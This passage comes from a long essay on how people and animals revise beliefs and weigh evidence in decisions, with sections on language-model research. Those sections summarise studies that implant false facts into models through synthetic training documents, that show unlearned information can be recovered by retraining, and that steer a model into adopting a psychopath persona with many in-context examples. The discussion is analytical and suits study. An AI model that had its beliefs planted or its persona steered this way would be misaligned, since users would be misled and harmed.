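| People who don't fit | Single cluster | Average of both clusters | Larger cluster only |
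|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| 25 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 60 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

If the man consults only the larger cluster, the first 19 exceptions don't change his stereotype, and then a couple more reverse it. In the other two models, the stereotype weakens steadily.

To see which pattern people follow, Spicer and Sanborn showed 116 psychology students summaries of 90 lawyers. Each summary gave three personality traits. Two-thirds of the traits, such as "lazy", "shy" and "incompetent", contradicted the stereotype of lawyers, and the rest were split equally between stereotypical and neutral traits. For half the students, 60 of the lawyers had only contrary traits. For the other half, the contrary traits were spread as evenly as possible across all 90. The students estimated how many lawyers in 100 had each trait at the start and after seeing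 6, 18, 36, 60 and 90 lawyers.

As the students encountered more lawyers, their estimates rose for the contrary traits and fell for the stereotypical ones. Estimates for the contrary traits were lower when those traits were concentrated in 60 lawyers, which is the subtyping effect again. For the stereotypical traits, the difference between the two groups of students wasn't significant on its own. The subtyping effect on contrary traits seemed to shrink as evidence accumulated, as the averaging model predicts, but this fell just short of significance (p = 0.062).

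Spicer and Sanborn conclude that people revise stereotypes by rational sorting, but their model fits support this less strongly than they appear to. On a measure where lower is better, the averaging model scored 11,926, the single-cluster model 11,929 and the larger-cluster model 11,937, so the first two are close. The best version of the averaging model also put every lawyer in a cluster of one, so it predicted no difference between the two groups of students, which was the effect it was meant to explain. The other two models fitted best with the assumption that students had already known 50 stereotypical lawyers, the highest number the researchers tried, so both might have done better with a higher limit.

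Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people ignore a subgroup until it outnumbers the rest. They fit better with the commenter's idea that a belief weakens gradually, but that idea needs one important correction. The commenter treats frequent meetings with Sandy as equivalent to meetings with other intelligent blonde people, but to someone estimating what blonde people are like, twenty lunches with Sandy are mostly evidence about Sandy. According to a textbook guide from Zanichelli (2016), contrary information has to recur, so that people can't explain it away, and it has to involve many members of the group, so that people can't put it in a subtype.

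Even many counterexamples to a generalisation don't establish its opposite. A man who meets many intelligent blonde people has good reason to drop the belief that "blonde people are dumb". But he usually meets many intelligent dark-haired people too, and "blonde people are intelligent" is useful only if hair colour helps him predict intelligence. He would naturally stop using hair colour to judge intelligence.

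### What survives extinction

Subtyping adds an exception but leaves the old belief in place. Extinction experiments show something similar in animals, where researchers can control the whole history of the learning.

Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, once extinction has brought *V* down to zero for a tone that used to predict a shock, the animal is back where it started. Three well-established findings contradict this:

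- **Spontaneous recovery.** Some time after extinction, the response returns even though the animal has had no further training. Pavlov saw this in his dogs.
- **Renewal.** A rat learns to fear a tone in one box and loses the fear in a different-looking box. When the experimenter puts the rat back in the first box, it is afraid of the tone again.
- **Reinstatement.** After extinction, the rat gets a few shocks without the tone. The next time it hears the tone, it is afraid.

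None of these procedures pairs the tone with the shock again, so the fear must come from something the animal had already learned. The usual explanation is that extinction adds a second memory, in which the tone is safe, and that this memory competes with the first. Similarly, a person who loses a fear of spiders in a therapist's office may feel it again in a garden shed.

A missing outcome can strengthen behaviour for a while, which we wouldn't expect if each one simply subtracted from the strength built up by past rewards. A pigeon that stops getting seed for pecking a button will often peck faster before it gives up, a pattern psychologists call an extinction burst.

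Extinction may sometimes erase the original association. Myers and Davis reviewed work on fear in rodents and suggested that several mechanisms may operate, depending on when and how extinction takes place. Extinction also seems to last longer when it happens early in life, which some researchers interpret as erasure, though others dispute this.

If stereotypes behave like fear in this respect, the man could lose his stereotype after a few years in the physics laboratory and have it return on his first night back in the bar. By the commenter's arithmetic, the stereotype should still be weak that night, because the night would add only the weight of one joke to a very small total.

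### Working out which situation this is

If an animal keeps both memories, it needs some way to decide which one applies. One theory proposes that it sorts experiences by latent cause, a hidden situation type that the learner infers. For a rat, the types might amount to "the tone means a shock" and "the tone means nothing". The procedure is close to the sorting of people into clusters:

1. The learner keeps a separate set of expectations for each situation type it has inferred so far.
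2. When something happens, it works out how probable each type is, based on how common that type has been and how well it predicts what just happened. It also considers the possibility of a new type.
3. It assigns the experience to the most probable type.
4. It updates the expectations for that type and leaves the others alone.

In the model Spicer and Sanborn used, with one choice of settings, the prior probability of an existing type is the number of experiences assigned to it divided by one more than the total number of experiences. The remaining probability goes to a new type. After ten tones, all assigned to one type, the probabilities are 10/11 for that type and 1/11 for a new one. Let α be 0.1, which means that the learner expects a situation type to be consistent.

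Suppose all ten tones came with a shock, and now one comes without. Under the existing type, the probability of this is only 0.1/10.2, or about 0.01, while under a new type it is 0.5. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.009 and 0.045, so the chance that the situation is new is 0.045/0.054, or about 84%. The rat assigns the tone without a shock to a new type. The old type still predicts a shock with a probability of 0.99, because this tone was not added to it.

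Now suppose that only eight of the ten tones came with a shock. Under the existing type, another tone without a shock has a probability of 2.1/10.2, or about 0.21, and the chance that such a tone belongs to this type is 80%. The rat adds the tone to the existing type and expects a shock less than before.

This accounts for the return of fear fairly naturally. Putting the rat back in the first box or giving it an unexpected shock makes the old situation more probable. As time passes, it becomes less certain that the latest situation still applies.

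The theory also implies that the old expectation can be changed by avoiding the large, persistent surprises that lead a learner to infer a new situation. Gershman and colleagues tested this in *Gradual Extinction Prevents the Return of Fear* (2013). They first taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock. Some rats then went through ordinary extinction, in which the shocks stopped at once. For a second group, the shocks became steadily rarer before they stopped. A third group got occasional shocks that became more frequent, to control for the effect of the extra shocks.

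The rats whose shocks were gradually phased out showed less return of fear than the others, both in an experiment that tested spontaneous recovery and in one that tested reinstatement. They had received more pairings of the tone with the shock than the rats in ordinary extinction, so they should have been more afraid if each pairing simply added weight and each tone without a shock removed some.

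The experiments were on fear in rats, which is very different from opinions about hair colour, but the stereotype studies support much the same advice. People tend to put a dramatic exception in a new category, while mild exceptions, mixed in with cases that fit, are more likely to change the old one.

### When something else takes the blame

The man's remaining option is to deny that Sandy is a counterexample. Samuel Gershman argued in *How to Never Be Wrong* (2019) that explaining away contrary evidence can be rational.

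His argument starts from the old point in the philosophy of science that nobody tests a belief by itself. A prediction also depends on auxiliary hypotheses, the background assumptions that connect the belief to what someone observes. If the prediction fails, the belief or at least one of the auxiliary hypotheses is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which.

Probability theory gives a definite answer about how to share the blame. Suppose the man is 90% sure that blonde people are dumb, and (unusually for a stereotype) he thinks this has no exceptions. He is 60% sure that Sandy is naturally blonde. He then finds out that she is clever, so both beliefs can't be true. If they were independent beforehand, three possibilities remain:

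- The stereotype is true and Sandy dyes her hair: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.
- The stereotype is false and she is naturally blonde: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.
- The stereotype is false and she dyes her hair: 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

These add up to 0.46. The stereotype's new probability is 0.36/0.46, or 78%, and the probability that Sandy is naturally blonde is 0.06/0.46, or 13%. His confidence has fallen by 12 percentage points in the belief he was surer of and by 47 in the other. In inventing an excuse, he has followed the rules of probability exactly.

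Astronomers did much the same when Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, some proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory.

However, a stereotype becomes harder to defend with separate excuses as the exceptions accumulate. If the man meets five clever women who look blonde, and he is independently 60% sure that each is naturally blonde, the stereotype can only be true if all five dye their hair. Its probability falls from 90% to 78% after the first woman, then to 59%, 37%, 19% and 8%. A single excuse that covers everyone protects the stereotype better. If he supposes that all the women in this laboratory dye their hair, and he initially gave that a 40% probability, the stereotype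 stays at 78% however many of them he meets. This may be partly why conspiracy theories appeal to people, since one hidden plot explains away all the contrary evidence.

The argument justifies how the man revises his belief, but it assumes the initial 90%. If he reached that figure by counting the same two friends' jokes as new evidence every week, his stereotype is unfounded even though his reasoning about Sandy is sound.

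The friends may protect the stereotype in another way. *Evidence for Heuristic Evidence Weighting in Real-World Beliefs* reports an experiment in which people with polarised opinions on a controversial topic read arguments that agreed or disagreed with them to different degrees. When at least one source was close to a person's existing belief, they heavily discounted the others and changed little. When even the closest source was some distance away, the others had more influence and beliefs changed more. On this account, Sandy has less effect on a man who keeps hearing from his friends, even if they say nothing about her.

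### Fears that seem to confirm themselves

Some beliefs appear to resist even firsthand evidence. A woman who is terrified of dogs can spend an hour with a friendly one and come away as frightened as before. One explanation, called a "trapped prior", is that her expectation is so strong that it changes her experience of the dog, and the altered experience then counts as support for the expectation.

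However, mixing expectation into experience only slows learning down. Suppose someone puts the danger from a dog at 0.9, while an impartial observer would say 0.1. If her perception is 80% expectation and 20% observation, she perceives a danger of 0.74. That is much too high but still lower than she expected, so with a learning rate of 0.2, her estimate falls to 0.87. Each visit to the dog closes 4% of the remaining gap between her estimate and the observer's, and after 50 visits her estimate is about 0.20.

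She is trapped only if she finds the meeting at least as bad as she expected, and her own panic could make it seem that bad. If a racing heart and sweating hands add 0.2 to how dangerous the dog seems, she perceives 0.94 and leaves more afraid than she came. This would also explain why therapists start with something mild, such as a photograph of a dog or a puppy on the far side of a park. If it causes no panic, she perceives 0.74 by the same arithmetic, and her fear begins to fall.

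This account is coherent, but many of the cases it is meant to cover have simpler explanations. People with phobias tend to avoid what they fear, so they may have seen hardly any evidence against it. A strong aversion to dogs can also be reasonable in someone who thinks a bite is unlikely, because a bite would be very unpleasant. In that case the fear comes from concept weight, and showing that the danger is small need not change it.

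The idea is even weaker when people apply it to politics. A voter rarely experiences a climate trend or a crime rate directly, as the woman experiences a dog. Most of the evidence comes from journalists, institutes and politicians, and someone who distrusts them will discount what they report. That person can keep the same view even if their perception works normally, and the remedy would be a source they trust rather than gentler exposure to the evidence.

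### Outcomes that flatter a choice

A more measurable form of resistance to contrary evidence appears in some experiments, where people seem to learn more from outcomes that were better than they expected than from worse ones. Researchers model this with a delta rule that has two learning rates, α⁺ for positive prediction errors and α⁻ for negative ones.

Unequal rates leave a permanent bias. If an option pays 1 with probability *p* and otherwise pays nothing, its average value estimate settles where the expected gains and losses cancel out:

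V = pα⁺/(pα⁺ + (1 − p)α⁻)

When α⁺ and α⁻ are equal, *V* equals *p*. If α⁺ is three times α⁻, an option that pays half the time looks as if it pays three-quarters of the time, and further experience does not correct the error.

Lefebvre and colleagues found this asymmetry in people in 2017. In 2020, Chambon and colleagues added two conditions that changed its interpretation. When people also saw what the rejected option would have paid, they learned more from its bad results than from its good ones. When they only watched outcomes that followed a predetermined choice, the asymmetry disappeared. So people learned most readily from outcomes that suggested they had chosen well, rather than from good outcomes in general.

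Other researchers suspect that much of this is a statistical artifact. Some people repeat a choice out of habit, whatever the outcome. A model with no term for habit can fit their staying with an option after a loss only by using a low α⁻. Sugawara and Katahira (2021) fitted a model with both unequal learning and habit, and found that habit explained the choices in their own web experiment. Of two older datasets that had seemed to show unequal learning, only one still did with this model.

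Stefano Palminteri replied in 2023 with a reanalysis of nine experiments on 363 people, including data from critics of the idea. Accounting for habit made the asymmetry considerably smaller, but it remained overall and in most of the individual experiments. The best current estimate is probably that the effect is real but smaller than the early studies suggested.

This bias could even be useful. *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) cites simulations by Lefebvre and colleagues in which optimistic learning worked best when rewards were rare and pessimistic learning worked best when they were common. The formula explains this result. If α⁺ is three times α⁻, the estimates for two options that pay 10% and 40% of the time settle at 0.25 and 0.67. The gap between them is wider than the true gap, which makes the options easier to tell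 apart. For options that pay 60% and 90% of the time, the same learning rates shrink the gap from 0.30 to 0.15, and the opposite bias would widen it.

Schubert and colleagues looked for the asymmetry in language models. They had Claude-1.2, an early model from Anthropic, play slot machines in four imaginary casinos, with 24 visits to each. A machine paid either 50 cents or nothing, and before every choice they gave the model a list of its previous results. In 50 runs, the average learning rate was 0.86 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.08 for worse ones. With rates like these, a machine that pays a quarter of the time would seem, on average, to pay 78% of the time. People show the same bias to a lesser degree.

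The asymmetry also appeared in seven other models, including GPT-4. As in people, it reversed for the machine the model hadn't chosen, and it disappeared when the text described somebody else as playing. Small networks trained from scratch to do well at such tasks developed the same pattern, which supports the view that the asymmetry can be a good strategy. But the two learning rules that Schubert and colleagues compared in the first task have no term for habit, so the objection to the human studies applies here too. The figures also describe language models that companies have since replaced.

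The part about choice matters most for the stereotype. A man who has only heard the joke hasn't made a choice. But if he turned down a blonde applicant last year, the results of Chambon and colleagues suggest that he may learn more readily from her failures than from her successes.

### Training a model to believe something false

Training a model on text that contradicts what it has learned resembles a person encountering evidence against a long-held belief more closely than the slot machines do.

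*Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) studied three ways of implanting false facts in language models. The simplest was to state the false fact in the instructions the model reads before a conversation. The second was to edit the parameters that seem to store the original fact. The third was to train the model on many documents, written by another language model, that took the false fact for granted.

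A model that repeats a false claim when asked might only have learned a phrase, so Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply it held the claim in three ways:

1. They asked questions that depend on the claim indirectly, such as rough numerical estimates several steps removed from it.
2. They challenged the model, or had it examine its own answer critically, and checked whether it gave the claim up.
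3. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to check whether the model represented the claim in the way it represents things it learned to be true.

Instructions and direct editing did poorly on these tests. Training on documents often produced beliefs that behaved much like ordinary knowledge. This fits the earlier finding that varied wording makes facts more usable than verbatim repetition does. Document training worked less well for claims that contradict basic world knowledge. A model could learn to state such a claim, but it tended to abandon the claim under pressure, and the probes could distinguish the claim from genuine knowledge.

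This resembles the difference between a mild exception and an extreme one. The model can add a claim that fits with most of what it has already learned. If a claim conflicts with much of that, thousands of sentences from the original training count against it, and the new documents directly address only a few of them.

Training a model on facts that contradict what it knows can also damage its knowledge of unrelated subjects. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) found that contradictory facts did far more of this damage than facts that were simply new to the model. The researchers suggest that a system should first detect that a fact conflicts with what it has learned, which ordinary training doesn't do. A network that changes the same parameters for every kind of text has no obvious way to store a contradictory fact separately as an exception.

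Models can learn to treat some statements as less reliable than others, though. In *Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) trained models on statements about who various made-up names referred to. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag agreed with other text in the training data, and statements with the second tag didn't. The researchers then trained the models on new statements with the same tags, but without other text that confirmed or contradicted them. The models learned more from the statements with the first tag. So a label can change how much a model learns from a sentence, at least when the model has already been trained on evidence of how reliable statements with that label are.

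### Removing a fact or covering it

Extinction in animals raises the question of whether a model that stops giving an old answer has lost the old knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They applied unlearning methods, which are training procedures meant to make a model forget something, such as dangerous information. They then retrained the model on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten and asked it about others. The facts were chosen so that none could be inferred from the rest, so the retraining did not reveal the answers.

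For facts that the models had learned in their original training, this recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. The information must still have been in the parameters. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) similarly reports that models which seemed to have forgotten something often recovered their original behaviour after a small amount of further training.

Retraining on a few forgotten facts brings back others that weren't included in the retraining. This closely resembles reinstatement, in which a few shocks without the tone bring back a rat's fear of the tone. The mechanisms are presumably quite different, and so is what was learned, but in both cases a test of behaviour beforehand would have suggested that the old learning was gone.

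Unlearning usually aims to stop a model from giving an answer, whereas Sandy gives the man a reason to believe something else. Training on many varied documents that contradict what a model learned might therefore change the stored information more thoroughly than unlearning does. To test this, researchers could implant a false fact until it passed all of Slocum and colleagues' tests, retrain the model on unrelated facts from its original training, and check whether the true answer came back.

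## How the heaviest concept wins a decision

Suppose the man from the bar needs an accountant, and one of the applicants is blonde. Three concepts are active as he reads her application. The stereotype has a weight of 5 and counts against hiring her. Her references and her professional qualification each have a weight of 3 and count towards hiring her. The commenter's rule is to work down from the heaviest concept until one leads by an acceptable margin. We can't tell from this rule whether she gets the job, because the commenter doesn't specify whether the two lighter concepts can combine against the heavier one, or how large the margin has to be.

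### Five against three plus three

In 1996 Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed a rule called take-the-best, in which a person looks at the most important piece of information first. If it favours one option, the person chooses that option and stops. Otherwise they move on to the next most important piece.

Under this rule, the man stops at the stereotype and turns her down, and ten more good references would not change his decision. Gigerenzer and Goldstein ranked information by how often it had pointed to the right answer. The commenter ranks concepts by weight, which a concept can gain through repetition alone, so a rule that works well with Gigerenzer and Goldstein's ranking can work badly with the commenter's.

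Weighted addition uses everything:

S(option) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Here *w* is the weight of a concept, and *x* is 1 if the concept favours the option and 0 if it doesn't. Hiring her scores 3 + 3 = 6 and turning her down scores 5, so the man hires her.

Take-the-best and addition always reach the same decision if every weight is greater than the sum of all the lighter ones, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1, but take-the-best requires less effort. With weights of 5, 3 and 3 they can disagree, and addition isn't always the better rule. If her references mostly repeat that she is qualified, adding 3 and 3 counts some of the same evidence twice.

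The commenter's margin doesn't fit either rule exactly. Taken literally, it is the lead that the heaviest concept must have over the next heaviest. The stereotype leads by 2, so if the man wants a lead of 3, considering more concepts can't help him, because lighter ones don't change the gap between the top two. The idea works better if he keeps a running total, subtracting the weight of each concept that counts against hiring and adding the weight of each one that counts in favour. If his margin is θ, he stops when the total is at least θ above or below zero.

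In this example the total goes from −5 to −2 to +1. If the margin is 5 or less, he stops after the stereotype and turns her down, as under take-the-best. If it is more than 5, he considers all three concepts and leans towards hiring her, as under addition. But a lead of 1 is below his margin, so he has to look for more information or settle for less certainty. So the same weights can lead to either decision, depending on how cautious he is.

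These rules also imply that he would make the same decision every time, whereas people often choose differently when they face the same choice twice. Softmax choice allows for this by turning scores into probabilities:

P(option) = exp(β × S(option)) / (sum of exp(β × S) over all options)

The number β determines how closely choices follow the scores. With scores of 6 and 5, the man hires her 55% of the time if β is 0.2, 73% of the time if it is 1, and 99% of the time if it is 5. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 106 and 105 would give the same probabilities.

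Softmax can be applied to single concepts or to their totals, so using it doesn't determine whether concepts can combine. If single concepts compete and β is 1, the stereotype wins with a probability of e⁵/(e⁵ + e³ + e³), or 79%. If totals compete at the same β, he turns her down only 27% of the time.

### When people stop at one reason

Researchers have tested take-the-best by giving people several facts about each of two options, such as two companies' shares, and asking which will do better. Arndt Bröder and others found that people are more likely to stop at the first decisive fact when they have to pay for each additional fact or recall the facts from memory. Time pressure has a similar effect. When all the facts are visible and free, many people's choices are better described by adding up the facts for each option.

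Not everyone follows the rule, even when facts are expensive. Ben Newell and David Shanks found that many people kept buying information after they had seen a fact that could have settled the choice. People also differ a good deal in the same task, so we shouldn't expect to find one rule that everybody uses.

This suggests that how the man meets the applicant may affect his decision. If he has her file and half an hour to read it, he will probably consider her references and her qualification together. If he has to form an opinion as she walks through the door, his decision is more likely to rest on the stereotype alone.

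### Why close decisions take longer

Evidence accumulation models predict both the probability of each choice and how long the choice takes, whereas softmax gives only the probability. In these models, a person repeatedly samples how good the options seem, with some random error each time, and adds up the differences between the options. When the total reaches a threshold in favour of one option, the person chooses it. This threshold is the same margin θ as before, but the running total now includes random error.

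Let *D* be the true difference between the scores of the two options. Suppose the total moves towards the better option at an average rate of D/2 per unit of time, and the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time. The probability of choosing the better option and the average decision time are then:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−θD))

T = (2θ/D) × tanh(θD/2)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in the brackets grows. The first formula is softmax for two options, with θ in place of β, and the second adds the timing.

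| Lead of the better option, D | Chosen, θ = 1 | Average time, θ = 1 | Chosen, θ = 2 | Average time, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (either option) | 1.00 | 50% (either option) | 4.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 | 88% | 3.05 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.60 | 99.8% | 1.33 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 0.20 | over 99.9% | 0.40 |

Close choices are slow because the total has only a weak tendency to move towards either threshold. The commenter's example of a person in front of a speeding car has a very large *D*, so the decision is quick and reliable. A higher threshold makes people more accurate but slower. For 6 against 5, doubling the threshold raises the chance of the better choice from 73% to 88%, but the decision takes more than three times as long.

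In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (2024), Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people first stated how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, from nothing up to $3. They then chose between pairs of the same snacks 210 times. People chose faster when the amounts they had stated for the two snacks were further apart, and an accumulation model described both their choices and their response times well.

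But those prices predicted the choices poorly. People picked the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. The usual explanation is noise, but another possible explanation is a bigger problem for the commenter's model.

### Values that change during the choice

All the rules so far assume that the weights are already there and stay the same while the person compares them. Zylberberg and colleagues argue that people construct at least part of a snack's value as they deliberate, from whatever comes to mind.

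They tested this by assuming that every choice raised the value of the chosen snack by a fixed amount and lowered the value of the rejected one by the same amount. The amount that best fitted the data averaged $0.18, so each choice widened the gap between the two snacks by $0.36. The updated values predicted later choices and response times better than the original prices did, though the researchers hadn't used response times to calculate the values.

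People's values seem to change as they choose. Updating the values worked better when the researchers went through the choices from first to last than from last to first. The order shouldn't matter if the values were fixed and the updating only corrected imprecise original prices, for example when someone priced two snacks the same but had liked the crisps more all along. People were also less likely to repeat an earlier choice between the same two snacks when more trials had come in between.

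The forward order also worked better in data from another laboratory, but it made no significant difference in two tasks from a third study. In that study, people alternated between choosing the snack they liked more and the one they liked less, which may have disrupted the pattern.

Something other than the act of choosing may change the value. In the account Zylberberg and colleagues favour, a person who is thinking about salt finds the crisps more attractive, chooses them, and is still thinking about salt a few choices later. They simulated this with a model in which successive impressions of a snack are slightly correlated, and the simulated choices showed the same apparent updating.

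For the commenter's model, this means that a concept's weight can't just be accumulated from past experience, because some of what decides a choice arises while someone is choosing.

### Only active concepts compete

Thinking about salt changes which considerations take part in the decision. The commenter's model already allows for this by comparing only active concepts. We can include it in the addition rule by multiplying each weight by the concept's activation, a number from 0 to 1:

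S(option) = a₁w₁x₁ + a₂w₂x₂ + a₃w₃x₃ + …

If the references are missing from the applicant's file, the stereotype counts for 5 and the qualification for 3, and the man turns her down under either rule. If all three concepts are fully active, the two rules lead to different decisions. If he reads the file in a quiet office where nothing reminds him of his friends' jokes, the stereotype might be only half active and count for 2.5. That is less than either of the other concepts, so he hires her under both rules.

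The weights stayed the same in all three of these cases. The concept with the most weight overall may not have the most influence in a given situation, so one fair decision doesn't show that the man has lost his stereotype. A single choice depends on activation multiplied by weight, and an observer can't separate the two without seeing him choose in several situations. The same problem arises with rats that seem to have lost their fear of a tone in one box but show it again in another.

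The model also becomes easier to fit to any decision. If the man makes an unexpected choice, researchers can always explain it by supposing that a different concept was active. To prevent this, they need to control or measure activation separately from the choice.

### Which features become a concept

One experiment suggests that value also affects how people form concepts, before those concepts compete in a decision. In *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) asked people to learn which of two fruits various cartoon characters preferred. The eight characters looked like Pac-Man and differed in colour, stripe direction and mouth direction, with two versions of each feature.

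In each block of trials, two of the three features determined the preferred fruit and the other was irrelevant. People knew that one feature didn't matter, but not which one. They could learn the answer for each of the eight characters separately, or work out which two features mattered and learn only four combinations. "Green with vertical stripes" is a simple concept in the sense used here, because characters with different mouths can activate it.

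The researchers fitted two learning models to the choices of 33 people, one with eight separate characters and a more abstract one with four combinations. The abstract model fitted better in 212 of 449 blocks (47%), and people learned faster in those blocks. In the first block, the model with eight characters fitted most people better, but by the last block the abstract model did. So people increasingly relied on concepts as they gained experience with the task.

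To test whether value causes this, Cortese and colleagues brought back 22 of the participants for training in a brain scanner. The participants earned money by making a disc on a screen grow. They didn't know that the disc grew when activity in their visual cortex resembled the pattern for one feature. The training thus paired that pattern of activity with a reward.

Each person then did 16 more blocks of the fruit task. The abstract model fitted better in 123 of the 176 blocks (70%) where the rewarded feature was relevant, and in 90 of the 176 blocks (51%) where that feature was irrelevant. Blocks from the same person aren't independent, so these counts make the result look more certain than it is, but a comparison within each person also showed a clear difference.

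The result supports the idea that people build concepts out of features that have paid off, but it doesn't show whether the reward helped people form the right combination or pick it out from several they were already considering. The abstract model also has an unfair advantage, because the researchers gave it the two relevant features from the start, while people had to discover them. The researchers also excluded people who failed too many blocks or completed too few, so the 33 participants were those who had learned the task reasonably well.

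Colour and stripes are very different from a social belief like "blonde people are dumb". But if the same process works for social concepts, the man is more likely to form a concept around hair colour when focusing on it has brought him a reward, such as laughs in the bar.

### Adding examples in a language model

Researchers who study people usually have to infer weights from choices, but with language models they can add considerations one at a time and watch the probabilities change. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) did this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, both by putting examples in the model's prompt and by steering its internal activity.

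Researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would make certain statements, such as that it would do whatever it takes to get what it wants. Before each question, the prompt included up to 128 others, answered as a particular character would answer them. The five characters included a psychopath, a narcissist and someone who believes life has no meaning. The researchers measured the probability that the model would answer the new question as the character would.

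Their equation uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an answer divided by the probability of the alternative. Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50%, +1 to 73% and −1 to 27%. The equation is:

log-odds = b + am + γN^(1−α)

- *b* is the model's starting inclination, which is strongly negative for a character it would not normally adopt.
- *m* is the strength of the steering, and *a* is how much effect each unit of steering has.
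- *N* is the number of examples, and γ is the strength of their effect.
- α reduces the effect of later examples. If it were 0, every example would count equally.

In the researchers' terms, steering shifts the model's prior belief that it is playing the character, the examples supply evidence, and the two effects add in log-odds. As an illustration, suppose *b* is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, so that the examples contribute the square root of their number. The table shows the effect of steering that adds 1 to the log-odds.

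| Examples in the prompt | Answers in character, no steering | Answers in character, with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 5% |
| 16 | 12% | 27% |
| 30 | 37% | 62% |
| 64 | 88% | 95% |

The same push adds 3 percentage points after four examples and 25 after 30, where it also reverses which answer is more likely. The number of examples at which the two answers are equally likely is:

N* = [−(b + am)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

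In the illustration, this falls from 36 examples to 25. A small influence can therefore flip behaviour if other influences have already brought the model close to the threshold. The same influence would seem trivial if tested after four examples.

The equation fitted the data very well. The researchers estimated its constants from some steering strengths and used them to predict the results at others. The predictions correlated with the actual values at 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for crossover points. Two other small models gave similar results, although the correlation for crossover points was only 0.91 in one of them. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama also followed the equation, but it needed only a few examples to adopt a character.

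The model combines considerations by weighted addition followed by a softmax, so lighter considerations still affect its behavior even when one is heavy. Enough examples can outweigh even a strong starting inclination against playing a psychopath.

The pattern broke down under very strong steering, which moved the answers back towards 50% even with many examples. In at least one other model, steering had no clear effect. The equation describes averages over many prompts better than individual answers, and the main experiments involved only two possible answers. The researchers call the constant *b* a prior belief, but they fitted it to behaviour, and any steady influence on the answers would look the same in the equation.

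### Stated beliefs and actions in long conversations

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured both models' actions and their yes-or-no answers to questions about themselves, before and after giving the models something to discuss or read.

In one set of tests, pairs of models debated 30 safety questions and 30 moral dilemmas, or one model tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures and then answered 51 questions on subjects such as gun control. To measure stated beliefs, the researchers asked the model to choose between two opposing statements. To measure behaviour, they gave it a task where its choice of action or software tool implied a position. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant would imply support for veganism. Another language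 model judged which position the action implied.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model changed sides.

| Model | Debate, stated | Debate, behaviour | Reading, stated | Reading, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |

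Geng and colleagues had another model present GPT-5 with facts and arguments over ten rounds. GPT-5's stated belief changed in 72.7% of cases and its behaviour in 43.3%. When they varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude, stated beliefs changed early and then levelled off, while behaviour kept changing.

The tests of belief and behaviour probably activate somewhat different concepts, so a change in one doesn't simply follow from a change in the other. The task and safety training also influence which tool a model chooses, so a persuasive argument might take longer to change its actions than its statements. This explanation fits GPT-5, but not Claude, whose behaviour changed more often in debates than its stated beliefs did.

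The effect of reading doesn't come mainly from the sentences directly about the question. Removing up to 200 of the most relevant sentences from the texts didn't consistently reduce how much the models' beliefs changed. Perhaps the general tone of a long text activates a whole outlook, which then affects answers on subjects the text hardly mentions, but the study can't confirm this.

Some of these changes may be ordinary variation, because language models can answer the same question differently each time. The researchers measured the changes immediately afterwards, so the results don't show how long the changes last. All four models in the table now have successors.

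### What investors expect and what they hold

People's statements and actions can also come apart over decades. The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel found in 2011 that how much people invest in shares depends on the stock market returns they have lived through. For someone with *n* years of experience, the return from *j* years ago has a weight of:

(n + 1 − j)^λ / A

*A* is a constant that makes the weights add up to 1, and λ determines how quickly old returns lose influence. Malmendier and Nagel estimated λ at about 1.3. Returns from before the person's own experience get no weight.

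In *Model-free and Model-based Learning as Joint Drivers of Investor Behavior*, Barberis and Jin (2026) fitted the same formula to survey data on what investors expected the market to do, and the best-fitting value of λ was about 37. The table shows what the two values of λ imply for someone with 30 years of experience, with the weight on the latest year's return set to 100%.

| Return from | Influence on holdings (λ = 1.3) | Influence on expectations (λ = 37) |
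|---|---|---|
| Latest year | 100% | 100% |
| 2 years ago | 96% | 29% |
| 5 years ago | 83% | 0.5% |
| 10 years ago | 63% | almost 0 |
| 20 years ago | 27% | almost 0 |

Investors base their stated expectations almost entirely on the last year or two, but their portfolios still reflect what happened to them ten or twenty years ago.

Investors' shareholdings also respond weakly to the returns they expect. Giglio and colleagues, whose work Barberis and Jin cite, compared the stated expectations of Vanguard customers with their portfolios. People who expected a return one percentage point higher held only about one percentage point more of their money in shares. Standard portfolio theory predicts a much larger difference.

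Barberis and Jin explain both findings by supposing that investors combine two estimates of how good each possible holding is:

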